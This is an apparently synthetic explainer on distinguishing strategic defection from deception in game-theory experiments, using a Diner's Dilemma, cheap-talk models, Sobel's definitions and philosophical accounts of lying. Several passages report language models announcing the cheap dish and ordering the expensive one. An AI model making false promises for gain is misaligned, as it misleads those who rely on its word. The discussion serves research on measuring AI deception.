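# Telling Strategic Defection from Deception in Language Model Game Experiments

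## What is the difference between defecting and deceiving?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, yet everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if nobody does. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, call the selfish action defection and the unselfish action cooperation. Deception, by contrast, means causing someone to hold a false belief, though accounts differ on whether the deceiver must intend this.

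Defection and deception often occur together, since a player who plans to defect can have good reason to promise to cooperate. But they also occur separately, and researchers who study language models do not always distinguish them. In these studies, models play social dilemmas, often after exchanging messages. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, count a model as lying whenever its action differs from its announcement. This rule counts a player that changed its mind as lying, just like one that never meant its announcement.

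### How a social dilemma works

Dawes (1980) defined a social dilemma as a situation in which each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but all players earn more if all cooperate than if all defect. One of Dawes's examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, when officials ask residents to cycle or walk. A single car makes a negligible difference to the air, so each resident is better off driving, but all of them are worse off if everyone drives than if everyone leaves their car at home.

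The best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has only two players. According to Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered it in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it. Two people have committed a felony together, and a prosecutor who cannot prove it holds them apart and offers each the chance to confess. A prisoner who confesses defects by telling the truth. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other receives the maximum sentence. If both confess, they receive moderate sentences, and if neither does, they receive minimum sentences. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

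Natalie Glance and Bernardo Huberman wrote about the Diner's Dilemma in *The Dynamics of Social Dilemmas* (Scientific American, 1994). In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version in which five diners agree to split the bill equally. Each diner then chooses an expensive dish, which gives 10 units of joy and costs 8, or a cheap dish, which gives 5 and costs 2. A diner's payoff is the joy from her own dish minus one fifth of the total bill.

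Take any one diner, and let *m* be the number of the other four who order the expensive dish. Their four meals cost 8*m* + 2(4 − *m*), which comes to 8 + 6*m*. Her payoff is then:

- with the cheap dish, 5 − (8 + 6*m* + 2)/5 = 3 − 1.2*m*
- with the expensive dish, 10 − (8 + 6*m* + 8)/5 = 6.8 − 1.2*m*

| Others who order expensive (*m*) | Her payoff from cheap | Her payoff from expensive | Gain from switching |
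|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.80 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 5.60 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.40 | 3.80 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| 4 | −1.80 | 2.00 | 3.80 |

If all five diners order the cheap dish, each earns 3.00. If one defects and orders the expensive dish, she earns 6.80 and the other four drop to 1.80, because they share the cost of her dish. If all five order the expensive dish, each earns 2.00. Switching to the expensive dish gains a diner 3.80 whatever the others order, because it brings her 5 more units of joy and adds 6 to the bill, of which she pays only 1.20. The other four pay the remaining 4.80. The temptation to defect comes entirely from the shared bill, since a diner eating alone would earn 3.00 from the cheap dish and only 2.00 from the expensive one.

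Ordering the expensive dish is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best for a player whatever the others do. When all five follow it, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only her own. If one player switched to the cheap dish, her payoff would fall from 2.00 to −1.80. Yet all five would prefer the outcome in which everyone orders the cheap dish. Dawes calls this sort of equilibrium "deficient".

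This reasoning applies to one-shot play, in which the diners meet once and order at the same moment. Repeated play can change it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe trigger strategies, under which players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect from that point on. Suppose all five diners adopt one. A diner who orders expensive tonight gains 3.80 immediately but loses 1.00 at every later dinner, where she will earn 2.00 instead of 3.00. If she expects four more dinners on average, and never knows which will be the last, she does better to keep ordering cheap. If the diners know which dinner is the last and care only about their own payoffs, cooperation fails. They will all defect at the last dinner, so cooperating at the one before earns them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier dinner, back to the first. In repeated play, defection can also be a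 punishment. A diner may order expensive because somebody else did so last week, and she may have warned everyone that she would.

### Announcements and cheap talk

Now suppose that each diner first announces to the table which dish she will order. Economists call such announcements cheap talk if they meet Farrell and Rabin's definition of "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect the listener's beliefs.

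Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two colleagues who want to eat together and are choosing a restaurant. One says where she is going and the other follows, because she has no reason to name the wrong place. The listener has no such reason to believe a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The speaker wants him to cooperate whatever she plans to do herself, and she would gain by breaking the promise whether or not he believed it. A diner in the Diner's Dilemma also wants the others to cooperate, since she gains 1.20 for each neighbour who orders the cheap dish instead of the expensive one, whichever she orders herself. Honest and dishonest diners therefore both have a motive to say "I'm having the cheap one".

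People still respond to such talk. Dawes reports an experiment, run with two colleagues, in which groups of eight played a social dilemma once for real money. Cooperation was 30% in groups that could not communicate, 32% in groups that talked about an unrelated subject, and 72% in groups that could discuss the dilemma. In a fourth set of groups, each person had to make a public commitment after the discussion. All of them promised to cooperate, which Dawes calls "the only reasonable statement to make no matter what one's intentions", and 71% did. The other 29% broke their word, but their choices do not show how many of them had meant to keep it when they promised.

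That missing fact is the private plan, the action a player intends when making an announcement. An announcement is insincere if it differs from the private plan, and broken if it differs from the action the player finally takes. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other.

### Five cases at one table

Suppose that four of the diners order the cheap dish and consider what the fifth, Maria, might do.

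| Case | Private plan when she speaks | Announcement | Order | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defection | expensive | none | expensive | 6.80 |
| Defection announced truthfully | expensive | expensive | expensive | 6.80 |
| Sincere promise, later abandoned | cheap | cheap | expensive | 6.80 |
| Promise never meant | expensive | cheap | expensive | 6.80 |
| False announcement of defection | cheap | expensive | cheap | 3.00 |

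Maria may order the expensive dish without saying anything. The diners agreed only to share the bill, so she has broken no agreement. Her companions may well have expected her to order a cheap dish, and she withheld her plan, meaning she kept back information without stating anything false. Players in some experiments can defect only silently. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, had models repeat a human study in which two players each made one choice, at the same time, in a single round. A player who defects there has pursued a higher payoff and asserted nothing.

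She may also announce the expensive dish and then order it. This costs the others 1.20 each, the same as if she had said nothing, though it does warn them. The warning is of little use within the one-shot game, since their own best order stays the same, but outside it they can ask for separate bills or eat somewhere else.

In the third case Maria promises to order cheap and means it, but then changes her mind and orders expensive. She breaks her promise, but she did not lie, if a lie is a statement put forward as true that the speaker believes to be false. People care about fairness and about looking foolish as well as about their payoffs. A diner who cared only about her payoff, and had calculated it, would never have planned to cooperate, because the extra 3.80 was available from the start. Dawes cites three studies that asked players what they expected of others, and in all three the players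 who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate themselves. Someone with that attitude can promise in good faith, then drop the promise when she hears her neighbour announce the lobster.

In the fourth case, Maria plans to order something expensive but promises to order something cheap. She is lying, but she deceives the others only if they believe her. To them, this case looks exactly like the one in which she changes her mind, because the announcement, the order and the 6.80 are the same.

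The British game show *Golden Balls* provides an example with higher stakes. Each episode ended with two contestants playing for a jackpot that averaged over $20,000, in what van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2011) describe in *Split or steal* as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. After talking, each contestant secretly chose "split" or "steal". If both split, they shared the jackpot. If both stole, they got nothing, and if only one stole, that contestant took everything. In one episode, which Radiolab replayed in *The Golden Rule* (2014), a contestant named Sarah told her opponent that everyone who knew her would be disgusted if she stole. He split, and she stole the £100,000. The recording doesn't show whether she had planned to, though most viewers would say she had, and in the extract Radiolab played she never quite said "I will split". *Malleable Lies*, a study of what contestants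 say before a choice of this kind, found that implicit or conditional statements were associated with less cooperation, which fits its suggestion that defectors prefer words they can later interpret as true.

In the last case, Maria cooperates but still lies. She announces the expensive dish while intending to order the cheap one, and then orders the cheap one. Shi and colleagues saw the same mismatch between announcement and order in one of their models, Llama 4 Maverick, which regularly announced the expensive dish and then chose the cheap one.

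A human version of this happened on the game show *Golden Balls*. Nick Corrigan told his opponent, Ibrahim Hussein, that he would certainly steal, and promised to hand over half the money after the show. Hussein argued, called him an idiot and finally chose "split". Corrigan had chosen "split" as well, and each man went home with £6,800. The threat worked because a contestant facing a certain stealer gets nothing whichever ball he picks, so Hussein lost nothing by splitting and kept some hope of a share. The same threat would not work for Maria, because a companion who believes her announcement still gains 3.80 by ordering expensive. The Radiolab hosts wondered whether Corrigan had been lying throughout or had changed his mind at the last second. If he meant to steal and share the money later, his announcement was sincere and his case is like that of the diner who abandons her promise.

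Hussein had pressed for both of them to split, with a speech about his father's advice that a man must keep his word. Years later he told Radiolab that he had always meant to steal, and that he had never met his father. So by his own account he was insincere when he talked about splitting, even though he did split in the end. An observer who checked only whether his actions matched his words would have judged him honest.

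Defection and false speech can therefore each occur without the other. Maria defects without saying anything false when she is silent or candid, and she speaks falsely without defecting when she announces the expensive dish and orders the cheap one. Her payoff is 6.80 in four of the five cases, so it can't reliably distinguish them. A record of her announcements narrows the possibilities, but only her private plan can distinguish a promise she abandoned from one she never meant to keep.

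### Why the label matters

Getting a selfish but candid agent to cooperate requires different incentives. Dawes describes changing the payoffs as the simplest proposal for producing cooperation, and it would be easy at this table. Separate bills would give Maria 3.00 for the cheap dish and 2.00 for the expensive one. A surcharge of more than 3.80 on the expensive dish would also work, although Dawes warns that somebody in the group must pay for rewards and policing. Teaching Maria to be honest would not change her order, because she is already honest. Shi and colleagues observed something similar when they had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 play the same game together. Both models began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. Within a few rounds they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and they continued to earn 2.00 each.

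Removing one incentive to lie doesn't make a deceptive agent trustworthy. Separate bills would remove Maria's reason to lie about dinner, but her companions would have no more reason to believe her the next time she could gain by lying. To deal with her deception, they could check her announcements against her later actions or insist on binding promises. A diner who promises sincerely and then gives in to temptation needs a milder remedy, such as placing her order when she announces it. A blanket penalty for every mismatch between announcement and action would also punish a diner who threatened to order the expensive dish and then ordered a cheap one like everyone else.

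## When does game theory say that a player has lied or deceived?

Game theorists study lying with models in which a sender who knows something gives a message to a receiver, who then acts. The meaning of her message determines whether she has lied, and the receiver's beliefs after hearing it determine whether she has deceived him. No lie can deceive a receiver who ignores all messages, so it matters when he has any reason to listen.

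### What cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk between people whose interests partly agree. The sender privately observes a number and sends a message about it, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, a job applicant whose employer will set her pay and workload based on how able he thinks she is. Sally wants him to overrate her slightly, so that he pays her more, but not so much that he gives her work she cannot do.

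Suppose that Sally's ability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and that she wants the employer's estimate to be as close as possible to 0.1 above her true ability. The employer cannot rely on exact figures from her. If her ability were 0.2 and he believed her claims, she would claim 0.3. If he subtracted 0.1 from every claim, she would claim 0.4.

The employer can rely on a vaguer statement. If Sally says only whether her ability is above or below 0.3, his best estimate is 0.15 when she says "below" and 0.65 when she says "above". With an ability of 0.2, she would like an estimate of 0.3, and 0.15 is nearer to that than 0.65, so she tells the truth. At exactly 0.3, she would like 0.4, halfway between the two estimates. At any higher ability, she prefers to say "above", which is also true.

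Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has this form, in which the sender in effect reports only the interval that contains her number. The further apart the two players' interests are, the less information the messages can convey. If Sally wanted the employer to overrate her by 0.25 or more, no division into intervals would work, so he would learn nothing from her message.

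Economists call that outcome a babbling equilibrium. The sender's messages are unrelated to what she knows, and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, even when the players have identical interests. If the receiver ignores the sender, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she chooses them at random, he is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when two people share a language and neither has a reason to lie, as when two colleagues are choosing a restaurant.

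### When a statement of intent is credible

A diner who announces her order is stating her plans rather than a fact such as her ability. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement of intent is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once she thought the listener believed it. If you and a colleague want to eat together, telling her which restaurant you are going to passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both, since a selfish player would want it believed even if she planned to defect, and would still want to defect once it was believed.

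In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a promise that passes only one of the tests. Two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin name Artemis and Calliope, each choose to hunt either stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag, each earns 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each earns 7. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0 and the rabbit hunter earns 8.

Suppose that Artemis promises to hunt stag. Her promise is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis earns 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, which raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. She would make the promise whatever she planned, so Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Calliope also has a lot to lose if she hunts stag alone,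 and should do so only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that Artemis will join her. Farrell and Rabin thought this was a strong argument but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the argument on students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Some students played a stag hunt and others played a prisoner's dilemma. In each pair, one student sent the other a written message naming an action. In some stag hunt sessions, the sender had to commit to her action before writing the message.

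| Game and order | Senders who announced the cooperative action | Those senders who took it | Receivers who took it after that message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message first | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Stag hunt, action first | 82% | 57% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 8% |

Without messages, players hunted stag only 35% of the time. So when the message came first, promises to hunt stag were informative and receivers believed them, contrary to Aumann's argument. The results fit his argument better when senders had already acted, as Farrell had suggested in 1988. Schlag and Vida (2013) built a model with the same pattern, in which talk about intentions leads both players to hunt stag but talk about past commitments is useless. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) also gives Aumann some support, from an experiment in which both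 players could send messages. According to Charness, the players announced the cooperative action 81% of the time but took it 42% of the time, compared with 19% without communication.

The order of play also affects what an observer can call a lie. In Charness's action-first sessions, senders who had chosen rabbits said 63 times that they had chosen stag. They knew what they had chosen, so these statements were lies. When the message came first, senders broke 19 of their 315 promises to hunt stag, but some of them may have changed their minds after sending the message.

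In the prisoner's dilemma, the messages were close to babbling. Senders cooperated about 10% of the time whether they had promised to cooperate (7 of 71) or announced that they would defect (2 of 19), so receivers learned almost nothing from a promise, and few acted on one. These students broke their promises far more often than the people in Dawes's experiment, who had discussed the dilemma and then made public commitments.

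### Sobel's definitions

If the students planned to defect when they promised to cooperate, they lied, but mostly to people who took no notice. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, provides definitions that keep these two facts apart. Let θ be the true state of the world, which the sender knows, and let a message have the accepted meaning "the state is one of those in the set Θ₀". The message is:

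- a lie if θ is not in Θ₀
- true if θ is in Θ₀
- the whole truth if θ is the only state in Θ₀

Sally's statement that her ability is above 0.3 is true but not the whole truth, so she is withholding information. The definition of a lie does not involve the receiver or the sender's purpose. Sobel supports this with an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to judge eight stories. The four they most often classified as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

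The definition of deception concerns the receiver's beliefs. Write μ(· | m) for the probabilities that he gives to the possible states after hearing message m. The message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message, n, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, the beliefs after n give the true state some chance, and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives it none. In other words, the beliefs after m are the beliefs after n with some pure error mixed in. If there are only two possible states, the formula reduces to a simple comparison. A message is deceptive if another available message would have led the receiver to give the truth a higher probability.

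Sobel decides whether a message is deceptive by comparing it with the other messages the sender could have sent, not with what the receiver believed beforehand. So a message can improve the receiver's beliefs and still be deceptive, if a fuller disclosure would have improved them more. A sender cannot deceive a receiver whose beliefs stay the same whatever she says. For example, a seller who exaggerates is lying, but she deceives nobody if her customers discount her exaggerations correctly. Sobel treats harm separately from deception, and calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a choice that earned him more.

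These definitions concern facts, but Sobel notes that they extend easily to statements of intent. It is natural to judge a promise against the speaker's private plan, so Maria's promise to order the cheap dish is a lie if she never meant to keep it. It also deceives her companions if a truthful announcement would have made them more confident that she would order the expensive dish. This definition of deception doesn't require that she intend to mislead them, and philosophers disagree about whether a definition should.

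By these definitions, the rate of broken promises that Shi and colleagues report in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* measures neither lying nor deception. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models did not choose to say anything false. They also tested one model at a time, so no other player formed a belief about what the model would do.

### Deceiving with the truth

A sender who expects the receiver to distrust her can try to mislead him by telling the truth. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, found that many senders did this. Each sender knew what two options, A and B, would pay both players. The receiver did not, and chose an option after reading a message that named either A or B as better for him. Option A was always better for the receiver and option B for the sender. In the version with the most at stake for the sender, A paid the sender €5 and the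 receiver €15, and B reversed these amounts. After sending the message, each sender said which option she expected the receiver to choose.

In that version, 59% of senders sent the false message. Another 32% sent the true message but expected the receiver to choose B anyway. In two versions where the sender could gain only €1, 25% and 28% of senders told the truth but expected not to be believed.

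Some of these senders might have disliked lying. To find out, Sutter repeated the experiment with teams of two or three people and filmed the senders' discussions. Of 68 sender teams, 52 told the truth, and 37 of those expected the receivers to choose B. In 34 of these 37 teams, the members argued that they would earn more by sending the true message because the receivers would not believe it. The other three teams wanted to avoid lying. Counting only false messages would make the teams look more honest than the individuals, although about the same proportion of teams and individuals expected the receiver to choose B.

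The recordings are good evidence of purpose, because the teams gave their reasons before they acted. But many of these attempts must have failed, because individual receivers followed the message 72% of the time, so a true message usually led them to the option that was better for them. Sobel judges deception by how the sender expects the receiver to respond, and by that standard these truthful messages were deceptive even when they informed the receiver correctly. Sutter adds that the tactic depends on having only two options. A receiver who distrusts a recommendation of A has only B left, but with a third option the sender could not predict the receiver's choice.

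### How many false promises can a receiver tolerate?

In a social dilemma, a false promise can mislead even a receiver who knows exactly how common false promises are. He may, for example, be a conditional cooperator, who prefers to cooperate if the sender does and to defect otherwise. Farrell and Rabin report that many people in prisoner's dilemma experiments behave as if they had such preferences. Suppose the receiver gets 4 from mutual cooperation, 3 from exploiting a cooperator, 1 from mutual defection and 0 if the sender exploits him. If he thinks the sender will cooperate with probability *q*, he expects 4*q* from cooperating and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from defecting, so he cooperates only if *q* is more than one half.

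Now suppose that 40% of senders will cooperate. Without messages, the receiver would defect. Suppose also that all the cooperators promise to cooperate, a share *r* of the defectors make the same promise, and the other defectors admit that they will defect. By Bayes's rule, a sender who promises to cooperate will do so with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*r*).

| Share of defectors who promise (*r*) | Receiver's belief after a promise | Receiver's best choice |
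|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | cooperate |
| 1/3 | 67% | cooperate |
| 1/2 | 57% | cooperate |
| 2/3 | 50% | either |
| 1 | 40% | defect |

False promises work only while *r* is below two thirds, much as an animal's bluff works only while bluffs are fairly rare. At *r* = 1/3, one promise in three is false, but the receiver still earns more on average by cooperating (2.67) than by defecting (2.33). A defector who promises exploits a reasonable belief.

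Below two thirds, a false promise is both deceptive and damaging in Sobel's sense, because the receiver cooperates and earns 0, when an admission would have led him to defect and earn 1. Between two thirds and one, a false promise is still deceptive, because an admission would have reduced his belief in cooperation to zero, but it does no damage because he defects either way.

If every defector promises, all senders say the same thing, so the lies leave the receiver's belief at 40%, where it started. Sobel's definition still counts a defector's promise as deceptive if the receiver would have taken her seriously had she admitted that she would defect, because she then had a more informative message available. If he would have ignored the admission too, the definition does not count her promise as deceptive. An experimenter applying the definition would therefore need to measure receivers'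 beliefs after both messages, including the one that nobody sends.

Nothing in the payoffs keeps *r* below two thirds. Making a promise doesn't lower a defector's payoff, and it may get the receiver to cooperate. If senders care only about their payoffs, defectors will therefore keep making false promises until promises stop working. False promises can succeed only if more than a third of defectors are unwilling to make them. That is possible, since Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

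Economists disagree about whether a receiver whose beliefs are right on average can be deceived. Sobel quotes Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, who reserve the word "deception" for false beliefs that are incompatible with ordinary equilibrium. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay about sender-receiver games, gives a counterexample. Suppose that 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and the other 2% are evil liars. Someone who answers yes to "Are you good?" has a 49/51 chance of being good, or about 96%. A listener who knows these figures should trust that answer, so an evil liar will fool him. It would be strange to say that she hasn't deceived him just because he knew there was a 4% chance of a lie.

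### Can conduct alone deceive?

A player can also mislead others without sending any message. If everyone knows which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, and knows that all the players are selfish, they should defect from the start, for the same reason as the diners who know which dinner is their last. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for a while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that this can be rational if one player thinks the other may be following tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. The other player, if selfish, can then profit by imitating tit for tat in the early rounds and defecting near the end.

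A modified version of the false-promise example illustrates this. The players meet twice, and the sender says nothing. As before, 40% of senders always cooperate. The rest are selfish and get 5 from exploiting a cooperator, 4 from mutual cooperation, 1 from mutual defection and 0 if the receiver exploits them. All selfish senders defect in the second round. If a share *r* of them cooperate in the first round, a receiver who sees cooperation assigns a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*r*) to facing a true cooperator, the same as for promises.

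Unlike making a promise, imitating a cooperative sender lowers a selfish sender's first-round payoff. A selfish sender who defects immediately earns 5 and then 1, a total of 6. An imitator earns 4 in the first round, then 5 if the receiver trusts her and 1 if he does not, for a total of 9 or 5. If every selfish sender imitated, receivers would stop trusting early cooperation, and imitators would do worse than open defectors. If none did, receivers would trust early cooperation completely, and a sender who imitated would earn 9. In equilibrium, two thirds of selfish senders imitate. The receiver's belief is then exactly 50%, and he cooperates in the second round one time in four, which gives imitators and open defectors the same expected total of 6. Early cooperation can therefore still persuade receivers to some extent in a game where promises that don't affect payoffs could not.

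This seems to count as pretence under Sobel's definitions. If the imitator had defected in the first round, the receiver would have known that she was selfish. By cooperating, she leaves him thinking it equally likely that she is a true cooperator. She would not have cooperated if he had known her motives, and Sobel calls this kind of deceptive move a bluff. Sobel also describes an earlier model in which a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's first tells the truth to win his trust and exploit him later. If true statements can deceive in this way, presumably cooperation can too.

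The label fits more easily when the victim has made a mistake. Sobel discusses a game by David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel in which two players, Row and Column, play twice. Half of the Row players are crude and always choose Up. The others are rational and choose Up in the first round and Down in the second. Column knows that rational players choose Up half the time but does not distinguish between the rounds. After seeing Up in the first round, he puts the probability of a crude opponent at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, when it is really one half. He therefore expects Up again and makes the choice that lets the rational player win the largest prize in the game.

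Receivers in the two-round dilemma make no such mistake, which is one reason to call the imitator's behaviour ordinary play. They know that two thirds of selfish senders imitate, and they allow for it. The imitator has also told no lie, because cooperating today has no accepted meaning such as "I will cooperate tomorrow". Her cooperation is real and benefits the receiver, who earns 4.75 on average from an imitator and only 1 from a selfish sender who defects twice. Finally, a definition broad enough to include her may include most skilled play by people with private information. Sobel accepts that players who randomise in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are typically deceptive if they have private information and their opponents can see their moves.

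A player's moves alone cannot show whether she has deceived her partner. A deceiver may cooperate early and defect at the end, but so will a conditional cooperator who expects her partner to defect in the last round. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, obtained better evidence by varying whether players could build a reputation and how likely they thought it was that their opponents were altruistic or irrational. The results strongly supported the reputation theory, which suggests that some players cooperated to influence their partners. But a player can want a good reputation and fully intend to deserve it. She is pretending if she already plans to defect while she is cooperating, and cooperates so that her partner will not expect it. If she chooses the best move in each round and finds at the end that it is defection, she has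 not deceived anyone.

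## Must a deceiver intend to mislead?

Under Sobel's definition, a sender can deceive without meaning to. Many philosophers would not call such a sender a deceiver, because they think deception has to be intentional.

### The traditional definition

James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", leaves out the intention, so Mahon thinks it is too broad. It would count Steffi as a deceiver when she lets Paul know about Friday's talk, whose subject is "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis.

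Thomas Carson would say that Steffi misled Paul, because in his usage (*Lying and Deception*, 2010) people can mislead by accident but can deceive only on purpose. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 definition of deception does not require an intention. It includes causing someone to hold a false belief, allowing them to hold one, and even keeping them from learning something true. Mahon replies that keeping someone from learning a truth leaves them ignorant, which is different from being mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga.

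Carson also considers a wider definition, under which a deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as she doesn't believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her under this definition but not under the traditional one.

The difference matters for promises. Before thinking about her order, Maria, the fifth diner, might tell the table that she will have the cheap dish. She has no private plan, so she doesn't believe her statement is false. If she wants the others to believe it and then orders the expensive dish, she has deceived them only under the wider definition.

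Another of Carson's definitions includes causing someone to persist in a false belief. By that definition, Maria can deceive a companion who already assumed she would order the cheap dish, if her promise keeps him from doubting it.

### Lies, misleading truths and silence

A person can lie without deceiving anyone, because deception has to succeed in misleading someone. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins, but the comrade is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied, since he believed his statement was false, but he did not deceive the guards about where his comrade was.

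Philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. Carson thinks not, and gives the example of a witness who saw a murder but testifies that he didn't, because he fears the defendant will kill him. The witness needs to make the false statement to stay alive, but he doesn't need anyone to believe it. If Carson is right that the witness is lying, showing that a player lied does not prove that she intended to deceive.

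People can also deceive without lying. In another of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter. Maria could palter by telling the table how much she enjoyed the cheap dish last time.

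Silence is harder to classify. Carson holds that withholding information can be deception if there is a "clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to provide it. For example, a tax adviser who knows of an exemption and doesn't mention it deceives her client, who will conclude that he cannot save any more tax. Mahon, reviewing *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that the expectation is enough. The client may be entitled to the information, but this does not show that the adviser intended him to believe something false, since she might have kept quiet out of laziness.

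Silence can also be a statement if people have agreed on what it means. A California court found a prospective juror, Eric Luis Meza, guilty of perjury after he did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated his silence as a negative answer.

Under the traditional definition, Maria's silence about her order is deceptive only if it leads the others to believe that she will order the cheap dish, and she keeps quiet for that purpose. Her silence could have this effect if the group had a custom that anyone ordering the expensive dish warned the rest. Without such a custom, the others can't infer anything about her order from her silence.

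### Deception without an intention

Some philosophers define deception by the function of the behaviour instead of the intention behind it. On this functional account, behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it misleads someone partly because it has that function. The function of a behaviour is whatever it did in the past that explains why it has persisted. Such accounts are common in the study of animals, whose signals can deceive whether or not the animals intend anything, but some philosophers apply them to people too.

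Women in Renaissance Venice, for example, used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils, because people considered large pupils beautiful. One explanation of their appeal is that pupils widen when a person is sexually aroused, so the extract gave a false impression of interest. The women did not know this, so they could not have intended it. If the explanation is right, they still deceived their admirers on the functional account, because the practice worked by creating that false impression. Steffi did not deceive Paul on this account either, because people don't announce talks to mislead, and the practice of announcing them has not survived by misleading anyone.

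The two accounts can disagree about a player who defects out of habit after a friendly message. Suppose Maria begins every shared dinner by saying that she loves these evenings and that friends should look after each other. Her companions take this as a sign that she will keep the bill down, but she then orders the expensive dish without thinking, as she does in every restaurant.

Under the traditional definition, Maria has not deceived them, because she did not intend them to believe anything about her order. This would probably still be true if she noticed the effect of her speech but kept giving it out of affection, because she would foresee their false belief without intending it.

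On the functional account, whether Maria is a deceiver depends on where her habit came from. If she copied the speech from her mother, who gave it at every family meal, its function is presumably to be friendly, and she misled her companions by accident. But suppose she tried several ways of starting a dinner and kept this one because her companions ordered less when she used it, perhaps without ever working out why. If they ordered less because the speech made them expect her to order the cheap dish, its function is to mislead, and she is a deceiver.

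This seems the more useful verdict for her companions, who lose the same amount of money whether or not she understands what she is doing. The traditional verdict is better if the question is whether Maria is dishonest, since she might be appalled to learn how her speech works. A record of one dinner is not enough to support either verdict, because the traditional definition requires evidence of what Maria intended and the functional account requires evidence of how her habit developed. To apply the functional account to a language model, researchers would need to find out which responses its training rewarded and whether those responses earned the reward by misleading someone.

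The functional account has more trouble with a trick invented on the spot, because a new trick has no record of success to give it a function. One could answer that a person's purpose also gives her behaviour a function, but the account would then rely on intention in some of the clearest cases of deception.

### Testing for belief and intention

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep intention in their definition but try to infer it from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game in which arrows show what affects what. It includes chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. In such a game, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

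- S intentionally causes T's decision
- T believes φ, and φ is false
- S does not believe φ

A player counts as believing φ if she acts as she would if she knew φ was true, and would have acted differently if she had known it was false.

To test whether a player intended an outcome, we change the game so that the outcome is certain to happen anyway. If this removes her reason for acting as she did, she intended it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate this with Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would not want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

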